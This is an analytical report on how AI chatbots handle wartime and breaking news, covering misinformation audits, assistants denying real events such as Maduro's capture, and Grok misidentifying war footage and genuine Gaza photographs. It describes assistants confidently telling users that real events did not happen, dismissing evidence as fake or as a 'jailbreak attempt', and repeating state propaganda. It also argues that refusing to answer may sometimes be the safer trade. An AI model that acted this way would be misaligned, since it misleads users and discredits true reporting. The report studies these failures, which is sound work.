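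The figures also don't rule out an effect of the war, because only some of the June claims were about it. Others concerned the shooting of two Minnesota state lawmakers, the US budget bill and the coming elections in Moldova. If the chatbots did badly on claims about the war and well on claims about the budget, their overall results could still look typical.

None of NewsGuard's rounds can serve as a calm baseline. The other months had crises too. Russia was fighting in Ukraine throughout, and in December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and the Syrian government fell. NewsGuard also picks claims because they are spreading, so every round tests the chatbots on the false claims spreading most widely at the time.

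The test also kept changing. NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) covered seven languages, while its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) covered only claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites. The chatbots failed to counter those claims 24 percent of the time, counting both false responses and non-responses.

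The list of chatbots changed less, although NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) added the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, which the August audit left out. NewsGuard listed ChatGPT-4 in 2024 and June 2025, ChatGPT-5 in August 2025, and ChatGPT-5.2 in January and May 2026. It named the other chatbots only by product, so "Claude" or "Grok" may have been a different model each time. GPT-6 Astra is too recent to have been in any of these rounds.

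### How much of the variation is chance

The 330 responses in June 2025 covered ten claims, with 33 responses on each. If responses about the same claim have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 32 × 0.3, or 10.6. The false-claim rate of 28.49 percent then has a margin of error of about 16 points, compared with about 5 if the responses were independent. The resulting range, roughly 13 to 44 percent, includes every false-claim rate in the table.

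The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but the table allows a rough check. Between July and December 2024, the monthly rates had a standard deviation of 8.4 points. If the 300 responses each month had been independent, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The observed variance was nearly 11 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. Six months is a small sample, and changes in the chatbots may account for part of the variation. Still, swings of 10 points between rounds seem to be normal for this monitor, whether or not there is a war.

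The two rounds in 2026 look more promising as a before-and-after comparison because the Iran war began between them and NewsGuard listed the same 11 chatbots, with the same version of ChatGPT, both times. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) put the false-claim rate at more than 28 percent, but the public summary of *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) gives no rate. Even if both rates were available, a difference of less than about 22 points could come from the choice of claims.

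The results for Le Chat are no more conclusive. It repeated false claims in 11 of 30 responses (37 percent) on general news in August 2025 and in 15 of 30 (50 percent) on the Iran war in April 2026, a difference of only four responses.

### A false report in respected newspapers

A claim from June 2025 shows more clearly than the monthly total how a war can mislead assistants. People on X posted a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 as evidence that a Chinese military cargo plane had switched off its transponder and flown secretly to Iran. The aircraft in the screenshot belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline in which a Chinese state airline has a minority stake. NewsGuard checked the flight histories and found that none had entered Iranian airspace. Flightradar24 confirmed this, and Cargolux published a denial.

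NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether Flightradar24's data showed that China had sent cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran, six days after the claim first appeared. By then, *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had run the story. Six of the chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Perplexity's account on X cited "multiple credible reports", but those reports apparently relied on the same misread flight data.

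This was the most widely repeated claim of the ten, so six out of eleven is the month's worst result, not a typical one. It does show that errors can persist well beyond the first hours. It also shows a limit of restricting assistants to trusted sources, since NewsGuard itself rates News.com.au 100 out of 100 for reliability. To avoid the error, an assistant would have had to notice that the reports shared one weak source, or give more weight to the airline's denial.

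### When chatbots stopped refusing

Between August 2024 and August 2025, non-responses in NewsGuard's series fell from 31 percent to zero, while false claims rose from 18 to 35 percent and debunks from 51 to 65 percent. This is the clearest change in the series, and it is unrelated to any particular war.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a rise in false claims. The subtitle of the accompanying press release (NewsGuard, 2025) says that the "average fail rate doubles", but the release also reports that the broader fail rate, which includes non-responses, fell from 49 to 35 percent. Both descriptions are correct because the first counts only false claims.

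In net terms, of every 31 non-responses that disappeared, debunks replaced 14 and false claims replaced 17. Whether that was a good trade depends on how bad it is to mislead someone. Suppose a debunk is worth 1, a non-response is worth 0 and a false claim does harm h. The change for every 100 prompts is then

14 × 1 − 17 × h,

which is positive only if h is below about 0.82. Anyone who thinks that misleading a person does at least as much harm as a debunk does good should prefer the more cautious chatbots of 2024, at least for prompts like these. During an attack h could be far above 1, for example if a person is deciding whether a road out of the city is safe. But a non-response isn't always harmless, because the person may turn to a worse source.

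NewsGuard's prompts also all concern falsehoods, unlike most questions about the news, so they are the kind of question where refusing does the least harm. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search for their questions on American and Canadian news, the chatbots' accuracy fell by 31 to 46 points. An assistant that went back to answering from memory, or declining to answer, would avoid some propaganda but lose much true information.

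NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. It says chatbots used to cite their data cutoffs or decline to discuss sensitive topics, but now draw on a polluted web and treat unreliable sources as credible. Web search probably explains why non-responses disappeared. Their share fell over several rounds, from around 30 percent in the summer of 2024 to about 12 percent in June 2025 and then to zero, which the choice of claims can't easily explain.

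The rise in false claims is less certain. With the same correlation of 0.3, the 17-point increase has a margin of error of about 22 points, so ten harder claims in August 2025 could explain it.

The results for individual chatbots also suggest that a chatbot can answer more questions without repeating more falsehoods. According to The Decoder, false-claim rates in August 2025 were 57 percent for Inflection, 47 percent for Perplexity, 40 percent for ChatGPT and Meta AI, 37 percent for Copilot and Le Chat, 17 percent for Gemini and 10 percent for Claude. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Claude's rate was the same as a year earlier, although all the chatbots now answered every prompt. Gemini's rate had risen from 7 percent.

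Perplexity debunked every false claim it was given in August 2024, but a year later it repeated almost half of the claims it was given. Adopting search can't explain the decline, because Perplexity has searched the web since its launch in 2022. The product may have changed, its search results may have become worse, or the claims may have been harder. Each chatbot gave 30 responses, so the difference between Claude's 3 false responses and Gemini's 5 means very little, though the difference between Claude's 3 and Inflection's 17 is large.

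### The July 2026 test of state propaganda

A year after the Israel–Iran war, the American public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on a test that also included search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* used 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a leading one, such as "why did this happen?", but no malicious prompts.

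In mid-July, NewsGuard manually entered the 30 questions, all in English, into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. It also collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and the AI summaries that the first three display above their results. NPR names the assistants but not their model versions.

NPR compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks and asked three things about each one:

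- Did it open with a direct and accurate answer, or challenge the misleading premise straight away?
- Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sources at any point?
- Did it reach the correct conclusion?

An answer with three yeses counted as a debunk, one with three noes as a complete fail, and one with a mixture as "muddled". NPR counted muddled answers as failures too when it calculated how often a chatbot debunked a narrative.

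On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June, all six chatbots rejected the premise, and Gemini traced the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign. When asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT said the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

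Meta AI gave a muddled answer about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI's statement that it had found no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than nothing but of doubtful use after several paragraphs of disinformation.

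NPR compared chatbots with search engines by looking only at answers that did nothing to challenge the falsehood. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the false story uncritically. This standard was lenient because one good link among several bad ones was enough to pass, even though users might not click on it. The chatbots still failed less often. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates to the search results.

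AI search summaries did worse than the chatbots. As a group, they debunked a majority of the narratives, but they left falsehoods unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the narratives they addressed, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing showed one for fewer than half. Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results and encouraged users to check the sources. The Bing queries that NPR had reported as failures later stopped producing summaries.

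Google objected to the method. A spokesperson said that many of the supposedly failed responses "provided useful context and links", and that the questions were rare and not representative of normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. The point about context has some force because NPR's strict coding counts a late correction as a failure. But it doesn't affect the finding that summaries did worse than search results, which is based only on answers with no challenge at all. Google is right that such questions are rare in an ordinary week, but they may be more common when a state is spreading a story about a widely followed attack.

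The chatbots did well, but the result isn't clear evidence that they have improved. All six were also in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, where the five other than Grok debunked an average of 71 percent of claims even though a third of the prompts were malicious. NPR's figure has a margin of error of about 13 points if answers about the same narrative have a correlation of 0.3. It is also better than NewsGuard's totals partly because it leaves out chatbots that had done badly, such as Perplexity and Inflection's Pi.

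The test also provides little evidence about the first night of a war, because some of the narratives were months old and NewsGuard had already fact-checked all of them. According to NPR, Wack's research has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers have also found that models may do much better once fact-checking articles enter their training data. The chatbots' advantage over search engines may therefore be smaller, or absent, before anyone has checked the story.

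### Errors about Iran and about other news

NewsGuard and NPR both test whether an assistant repeats a known falsehood. Forum AI, an American start-up, instead graded whole answers to questions about the news. Campbell Brown, formerly head of news partnerships at Meta, co-founded the company in 2025. *Introducing NewsBench*, which Forum AI published in May 2026, describes 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, which produced 12,542 responses over several months. The paper mentions GPT-5.5 in one example but otherwise mostly identifies the chatbots by product, not by model version.

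About 30 percent of the responses contained at least one factual error. For answers about elections, the share was nearly 36 percent, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The widely reported figure that 90 percent of answers about the midterm elections were flawed also includes political slant and citations of foreign state media.

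The most useful results for judging a crisis come from Forum AI's white paper, as Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports them:

| Type of prompt | Responses with a factual error |
|---|---|
| Evergreen | 26% |
| Breaking news | 44% |
| Economy, prices and tariffs | 27% |
| Iran and war powers | 45% |

Unlike NewsGuard's series, this study compares different kinds of question using the same four products and grading system. Error rates were 18 points higher for breaking news than for evergreen questions, and 18 points higher for questions about Iran than for those about the economy. This is the best evidence in any of these audits that assistants do worse on the subjects that matter in a crisis.

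It is weaker evidence that a war makes chatbots less accurate than other breaking news does. The rate for Iran was almost the same as for breaking news in general, so the novelty of the events could explain all of it. The categories overlap, though. If many of the Iran prompts were about settled matters, such as which war powers the US Congress holds, the chatbots did worse on the Iran prompts than novelty would predict. Separating the Iran prompts about breaking news from those about settled matters would help resolve this.

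The grading may also have exaggerated the gap. Forum AI used AI judges, which it adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86 percent of the time. A judge that relied on an outdated report would mark correct answers about a war as wrong. In one of Forum AI's examples, Grok said that US assessments found no effective Iranian navy, air force or advanced air defences operational, while public reporting described them as degraded. That looks like a real error, but reporting on such matters can change within days. Anthropic asked to review the study's underlying data, and the other three companies did not comment to Bloomberg.

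For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 45 percent of more than 3,000 responses had at least one significant problem. The most common was poor sourcing, found in 31 percent of responses, and 20 percent contained factual inaccuracies.

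The rankings differ sharply between these audits. In NewsGuard's August 2025 round, Claude repeated the fewest falsehoods and ChatGPT was among the worse performers. In Forum AI's study, 9 percent of ChatGPT's responses contained an error, compared with 25 percent for Gemini, 41 percent for Claude and 43 percent for Grok. The models had changed between the two audits, but the audits also measure different things. Claude may be good at rejecting a false story and still get a date or a figure wrong.

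Answer length could also matter. If 2 percent of an assistant's statements are wrong, an answer with 5 statements has about a 10 percent chance of containing an error, and one with 20 has about a 33 percent chance. An organisation choosing an assistant for a crisis should therefore decide which kind of mistake worries it more before consulting any ranking.

Forum AI also found that about 15 percent of all responses cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet, such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT. Among responses to foreign policy prompts, the share was 35 percent. ChatGPT had the highest rate on those prompts, at 51 percent, followed by Grok at 44 percent. Citing these outlets can be appropriate, such as when someone asks what the Chinese government has said. ChatGPT also made the fewest factual errors overall, so an assistant can evidently cite state media often and still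 get most facts right.

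## When an assistant denies that a real event has happened

NewsGuard and NPR test assistants only on false stories, so their audits can't detect when an assistant denies a real event. The best-known case occurred on 3 January 2026, a few hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

### Four answers on one morning

Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the two worst answers, from ChatGPT and Perplexity. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen", added that Maduro was still in power, and blamed the user's supposed confusion on causes including "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity said that credible reporting did not support the question's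 premise, that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Gemini reported the capture, and so did Claude after initially balking.

Accurate reports already existed when WIRED asked, as the AI critic Gary Marcus points out in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, so this was not a data void. He tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, found the problem gone and supposed that OpenAI had patched it. Slashdot readers also got up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that afternoon.

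If there was a patch, it didn't cover every wording. On 5 January the Tow Center repeated WIRED's prompt and got a correct answer. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) describes a test on the same day in which the Indian news site asked four assistants several questions about the capture. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it and cited sources. ChatGPT cited news reports but treated them as speculation. When the reporter asked whether the capture was legal, ChatGPT said that Donald Trump was not the sitting president and the event was fictitious.

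### Old memory or a missing search

WIRED called the denials "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Marcus gave much the same explanation. In CJR, the Tow Center blamed search routing instead, because ChatGPT answered correctly two days later. It also objected to the word "expected", arguing that a company has sold a defective product if it advertises real-time search but the product doesn't search when asked a plain question about current events.

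The two explanations are compatible. The cutoff explains what the wrong answers contained. In text from before September 2024, Maduro was in power and Trump had not yet won the election, which matches ChatGPT's answers to Republic World. (Republic World gives the model's cutoff as August 2025, but a model trained on text up to that date should have identified the president correctly.) Routing explains why ChatGPT answered from its training data when it could have searched for the news.

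Neither explains why ChatGPT's answer was so certain. A model with no text from 2026 could have answered that it had no information about recent months. "That didn't happen" is a much stronger claim, and the lack of any record doesn't prove it.

Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, gave WIRED a different explanation: the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on it, so the answer may have relied on old data. This is also a routing failure, though it concerns how much effort a question gets as well as whether to search. It is unclear from Dwyer's account what triggered the flag. If it was the improbability of the claim, the system reduced its effort when it should have increased it, since a claim that US forces have seized a president is easy to check and a mistake about it is serious.

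Models differ widely in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real users to four models through their developer services. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14 percent of the prompts, DeepSeek V4 Flash for 58 percent, Grok 4.3 for 77 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83 percent.

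They also gave GPT-5.3-chat the search instructions of o4-mini, an older OpenAI model that ran a search on 63 percent of the prompts. GPT-5.3-chat then searched on 17 percent of the prompts, up from 14 percent. Rewriting the instructions may therefore do little for a company that wants to fix its routing quickly, but the company can still force a search.

The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about facts in the news of 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs. Some questions contained a hint about time, such as a year or the word "recent". The table shows how often three of the models searched.

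| Model | Questions with a time hint | Questions without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

WIRED's question had no time hint, and assistants more often skip the search for such questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan compared questions with and without time hints only after seeing the results, and they ran each question only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Skipping the search also doesn't always lead to a false statement. In their study, Mistral Small skipped it for 152 questions, but it chose the option "not enough information" for 90 of those and a wrong answer for only 20.

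### Why improbable events are the easiest to deny

Bayes' rule shows how a reasonable judge would treat a surprising report:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event happened than if it didn't. Suppose the odds of US forces capturing Maduro in a given month were 1 to 10,000, judging by everything written before the cutoff. Someone then asks why they captured him. People are more likely to ask this if the capture happened, but they also ask it after reading a hoax, so suppose the ratio is 100. The odds are now 1 to 100, and a denial looks sensible. If a search then finds reports from several news agencies, the ratio for that evidence might be 10,000, which brings the odds to 100 to 1 in favour.

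Language models don't carry out this calculation, and the numbers are invented, but the example shows why answering from memory fails on the events that surprise people most. If someone asks whether Russia has launched another drone attack on Ukraine, an assistant can skip the search, say yes and probably be right, so nobody notices the same routing failure.

Some evidence suggests that models fall back on general plausibility. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) had a model judge false claims about eight events it had no knowledge of, and name the basis for each verdict. Of the 240 verdicts in the final set, the model attributed 122 to general knowledge, 108 to no reliable basis, 9 to a match with a known conspiracy template and 1 to recall of specific facts. These labels are self-reported, so they are weak evidence of how the model reached its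 verdicts. Although general knowledge is a good basis for rejecting a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips, it is a poor one for judging whether an event without close precedent has happened.

Companies also train models to challenge false premises, with good reason, since chatbots often accepted them in Suzgun and colleagues' study. But a question with a true premise can look just like one with a false premise. WIRED asked why a real event had happened, and NPR asked leading questions of the same kind about invented events. If Maduro's capture had been a hoax, ChatGPT's answer about it would have counted as a debunk by NPR's standard.

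In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced this kind of error in Tülu 3, a model whose training data is all public, to about 250 training examples. These examples correct the false premise in questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned from them to reject questions of this form even when the premise was true. When someone asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it.

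The researchers then retrained the model on different mixtures of examples. The model rejected fewer true facts when they removed some of the false-premise examples or added questions with true premises. Every version still rejected more than 90 percent of the false premises. The trade-off is therefore avoidable, at least for simple questions about inventors.

Murray and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that lead commercial models to wrongly contradict users. Of the 75 final prompts for each model, 52 percent produced a clear failure in Claude Haiku 4.5, 39 percent in Sonnet 4.5, 23 percent in GPT-5.1, 12 percent in Gemini 3 and 9 percent in Opus 4.5. The search was designed to find failures, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. Some of the answers resemble the Maduro denials. One model's response to a question about Article 33 of China's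 Veterans' Law called it a "fabricated jailbreak attempt", meaning a trick to make the model break its rules.

Auditors can catch excessive doubt only if they score true and false claims separately. *CausalT5k* (2026), a test of reasoning about cause and effect, scores them this way. Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96 percent of the invalid claims in a 100-item sample but accepted only 40 percent of the valid ones. GPT-5.2 rejected all the invalid claims and accepted 90 percent of the valid ones. An audit that used only invalid claims would have given the two models nearly equal scores.

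### When search results contradict memory

Running a search doesn't always settle the matter, because the model's answer still depends on both the results and what it learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, 2024) tested this by giving six models documents with altered facts. Their usual mistake was to replace a correct answer with the document's wrong one, which they did more than 60 percent of the time. But they adopted the document's version less often when it was further from the truth or when they were more confident in their first answer.

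Those models are now old, but the pattern suggests how a model could reject a true report. A model trained on years of text that names Maduro as president will be confident that he is, and a report of his capture departs from that text about as far as a news report can. The tendency that protects a model from absurd errors in a document would also make it less likely to accept the report.

When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, it denied that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he gave it news articles and images, and it replied that they were AI-generated. Karpathy then found that Google Search was switched off. Once he turned it on, the model accepted the date. Favoring search results over evidence from users may be a reasonable default when users often try to trick models,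 but it makes it hard for a user to correct an assistant that hasn't searched.

Even with search on, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes treated real news as invented in its visible reasoning. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user asked it in February 2026 who led the US Department of War. Its reasoning described the search results as suggesting "alternate reality or satire", but it correctly answered Pete Hegseth. The user reports that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer. In these examples, it eventually relied on the search results over its memory, but this took extra time.

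Grok's answers about the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk were less stable. A gunman shot him at a Utah university on 10 September 2025, and CBS News found a dozen posts from the following day in which Grok said he was alive. Futurism reported that Grok later acknowledged his death, then reversed itself and called the reports "satirical". Perplexity's account on X also denied the shooting a day after it happened, according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). Its reply, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, told a user that the original post seemed to contain "some misinformation". It isn't clear whether either assistant had searched before answering, so these cases could be routing failures, conflicts with memory or both.

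### Telling this failure from others

A user who gets a surprising denial can learn a lot by asking again. The best way is to start a new conversation, turn search on, include today's date in the question and ask for the date of the latest source.

| What the assistant does | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Denies the event without links, then confirms it with search on | Search routing |
| Denies it with links that are all older than the event | An outdated copy of the web, or poor search terms |
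| Links to current reports but calls them fake, satirical or hypothetical | Memory outweighing the evidence |
| Finds no reliable report even with search on | A data void, or no such event |
| Confirms the event but gets details wrong | Errors in finding or reading sources |

The date an assistant gives is often the quickest sign that its answer is out of date. Perplexity firmly dismissed the question, but its phrase "as of late 2025" showed that its answer did not cover January. An assistant can also misstate a source's date, so opening the source is safer.

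Links are a fairly good sign that an answer is based on real sources. In conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, ChatGPT invented about 2 percent of the web addresses it cited from searches. The researchers also used an AI judge to score the factuality of individual claims from GPT-5.3-chat. Claims that the linked page supported averaged 3.47 out of 5, while claims from memory averaged 2.60.

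If an assistant confirms an event after being made to search, that answer also needs checking. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on questions that have an answer but worse at declining to answer those that don't, including questions with a false premise. Models declined much more often when the search results contained evidence against the premise, but in the first hour of a hoax, such evidence may not have been published yet.

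Misidentifying footage of an event can look like denying that the event happened, but it is a separate problem. For example, Factnameh reported that Grok misidentified footage of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as being from Pakistan in 2014.

### Beyond wars and older models

These failures also occur outside geopolitics. Kirk's killing was a domestic crime, and Pathirage and Srijomkwan's questions covered technology, health, business and entertainment. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 treated a newsletter about the AI industry in 2025 as fiction. In each case, the world had changed since the model was trained.

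Crises may still produce more denials than other news, because they include more events that would have seemed absurd a week earlier. Unlike an earthquake in Japan, the capture of a president does not fit what a model has learned. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing how often assistants deny improbable political events and improbable events of other kinds, such as the overnight collapse of a large bank. If assistants denied both equally often, the cause would be the events' improbability rather than any connection to war.

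Whether current models still make this mistake is less clear. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, assistants searched more often over time, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, searched more than others. That should make denials rarer. But GPT-5.3-chat rarely searched, even though it came out in March 2026, two months after the Maduro case.

The death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, during the Iran war was another improbable event. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war*, ChatGPT and Gemini both reported the death in response to a prompt from 2 March, though ChatGPT added speculation and Gemini got some details wrong. This was an easier test than WIRED's because the prompt gave the date and asked for sources, which made a search very likely. In 2026, the American anti-hate group ADL found signs that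 chatbots answering in Persian had no information about the war.

Nobody seems to have published an example of a comparable denial by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Asking them WIRED's question now would prove little, because their training data covers the months after Maduro's capture. A fair test would be to ask them about an event after their training cutoff, within hours of it happening and without mentioning the date.

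## Misidentified war photographs and footage

An assistant can accept a fake or an old clip as footage of the current war, which leads people to believe in something that never happened. It can also dismiss a genuine photograph as AI-generated or as a picture of some earlier disaster. This gives people a reason to doubt a real event, as ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture did.

Most documented cases concern Grok. It answers in public on X, where journalists can find its mistakes, while most people use other assistants in private. The cases therefore can't show that Grok is worse than its competitors, but they show what kinds of mistakes occur.

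### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025. By the next day, people on X were sharing a video in which the Pakistani armed forces' chief spokesman seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. When a user asked about the video, Grok answered that there was "no evidence suggesting it is AI-generated" and that the content matched official statements in credible news reports. *Why Grok's AI Fact-Checks On Operation Sindoor Cannot Be Trusted* (Chowdhury, 2025) reports that Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed that the video was a deepfake, meaning synthetic footage of a real person.

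Grok also mistook a video game clip for a real dogfight, and an old video of wildfires in Chile for an Indian attack on the Pakistani city of Sialkot. Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* reports that Grok identified old footage of Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, and said that a burning building in Nepal "likely" showed Pakistan's response to Indian strikes.

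In all five cases, Grok accepted false or unrelated material. Chowdhury records no corrections but notes that many of Grok's other answers about the conflict were accurate. The reply about the spokesman suggests one cause of the errors. Grok seems to have checked whether the story agreed with the news, but convincing fakes usually agree with the news too.

### One fake video and 312 answers

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) starts with about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June 2025, when Israel launched surprise strikes on Iran. A GPT-4.1 classifier flagged nearly 130,000 of them as related to the conflict. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification, the most common topic.

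The researchers drew their findings on accuracy from a few cases they read closely, rather than from grading all 130,000 posts. The main case was an AI-generated video of a ruined airport. The person who posted it said it showed Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion airport and challenged people to check it with Grok, which contradicted him. The video still reached more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times.

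Grok's replies contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Some denied that anything had hit the airport, while others attributed the damage to a real Houthi missile attack on 4 May. Some placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Some also cited the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

In 31 percent of the replies posted before X displayed a correction, Grok said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The share rises to 34 percent if it includes replies that accepted the damage but named another airport. Because all the replies concern one video, these figures measure how consistent Grok was, not how often it misidentifies war footage in general.

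If each reply had an independent 31 percent chance of confirming the video, two people asking about it would have received conflicting verdicts about 43 percent of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). Asking twice would have helped somewhat, since two matching replies would have been wrong about 17 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for a single reply.

The correction was a Community Note, a short text by volunteer contributors that X displays under a post if enough raters find it helpful. The earliest screenshot with the note dates from 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some of its replies still called the footage real. Given the timing and the citations, the note almost certainly improved Grok's answers.

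Among posts that users ask Grok about, those about war are the most likely to receive a Community Note, but only 7.09 percent do, according to *Asking Grok* (2026). Contributors also need time to write notes. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok to verify. Even when a post received a note, somebody had usually asked Grok about it before anyone had written one.

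Another fake video in DFRLab's study showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after a supposed Iranian strike. Grok called it real several times, citing CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had reported real strikes, but their reports would have existed whether or not the video was genuine, so they provided almost no evidence about it.

Grok did better with a rumour that involved no footage. A post with over four million views claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently said that it could not verify the claim.

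NPR asked other assistants similar questions about images that month. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one picture did not come from the current war, but attributed it to the wrong military operations. Claude said that it couldn't authenticate the material, MPR News reports.

### Real photographs from Gaza

In July and August 2025, Grok repeatedly placed genuine photographs of hungry children in Gaza in other countries and other years.

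| Photograph | Grok's answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A girl seeking food at a community kitchen in Gaza City, 26 July 2025 | A Yazidi girl fleeing ISIS in Iraq, 2014 | DW |
| Two-year-old Yazan and his mother at home in the Shati refugee camp, 23 July 2025 | A hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, 2016 | DW |
| Nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms in Gaza City, 2 August 2025 | Seven-year-old Amal Hussain in Yemen, 2018 | Orsini and Mahieddine |

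DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced the first photograph to the Associated Press with a reverse image search. The agency's records gave the photographer, date and place, and its other pictures included the same girl from another angle. It also had records of the photograph of Yazan. The third picture came from the news agency AFP, whose reporters spoke to Mariam's mother. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) write in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that Mariam weighed 25 kilograms before the war and 9 when her mother spoke to AFP.

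Users on X cited Grok's answers as proof that the people sharing the photographs were lying. They accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament, of spreading disinformation for posting Mariam's picture. After Grok gave the wrong location for another AFP photograph, they accused the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation.

Grok eventually acknowledged its mistake about Mariam, but the next day it again told other users that the picture came from Yemen. Correcting an assistant in one conversation does not retrain the model, so the next person to ask may get the same wrong answer. Mistral's Le Chat, which is partly trained on AFP's articles, also answered that the picture came from Yemen. Asking again or trying a second assistant would have helped with the airport video, but it could have made people more confident in this error.

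Community Notes are also less useful here, because X displays only notes that label a post misleading. Wack and Warren found 2,981 notes in which contributors vouched for posts that users had questioned, and X could show none of these notes. Readers can therefore learn from a note that an airport video is fake, but not that a photograph from Gaza is genuine.

### The war on Iran, from February 2026

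The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That day, mentions of Grok on X rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. On 5 March, Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged people to fact-check any post with Grok. RTÉ and Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, found several errors in Grok's answers.

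| What the material showed | Grok's answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flames along a boulevard in Tehran after Israeli strikes | A wildfire in Los Angeles, 2017 | RTÉ |
| A fire near Glasgow's Central Station, with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv | Damage from Iranian missile debris in Tel Aviv | RTÉ |
| A real scene in Tehran | Italy, because of "Italian tricolor flags" | RTÉ |
| AI-generated missiles falling on Israel like rain | Real footage | Factnameh |
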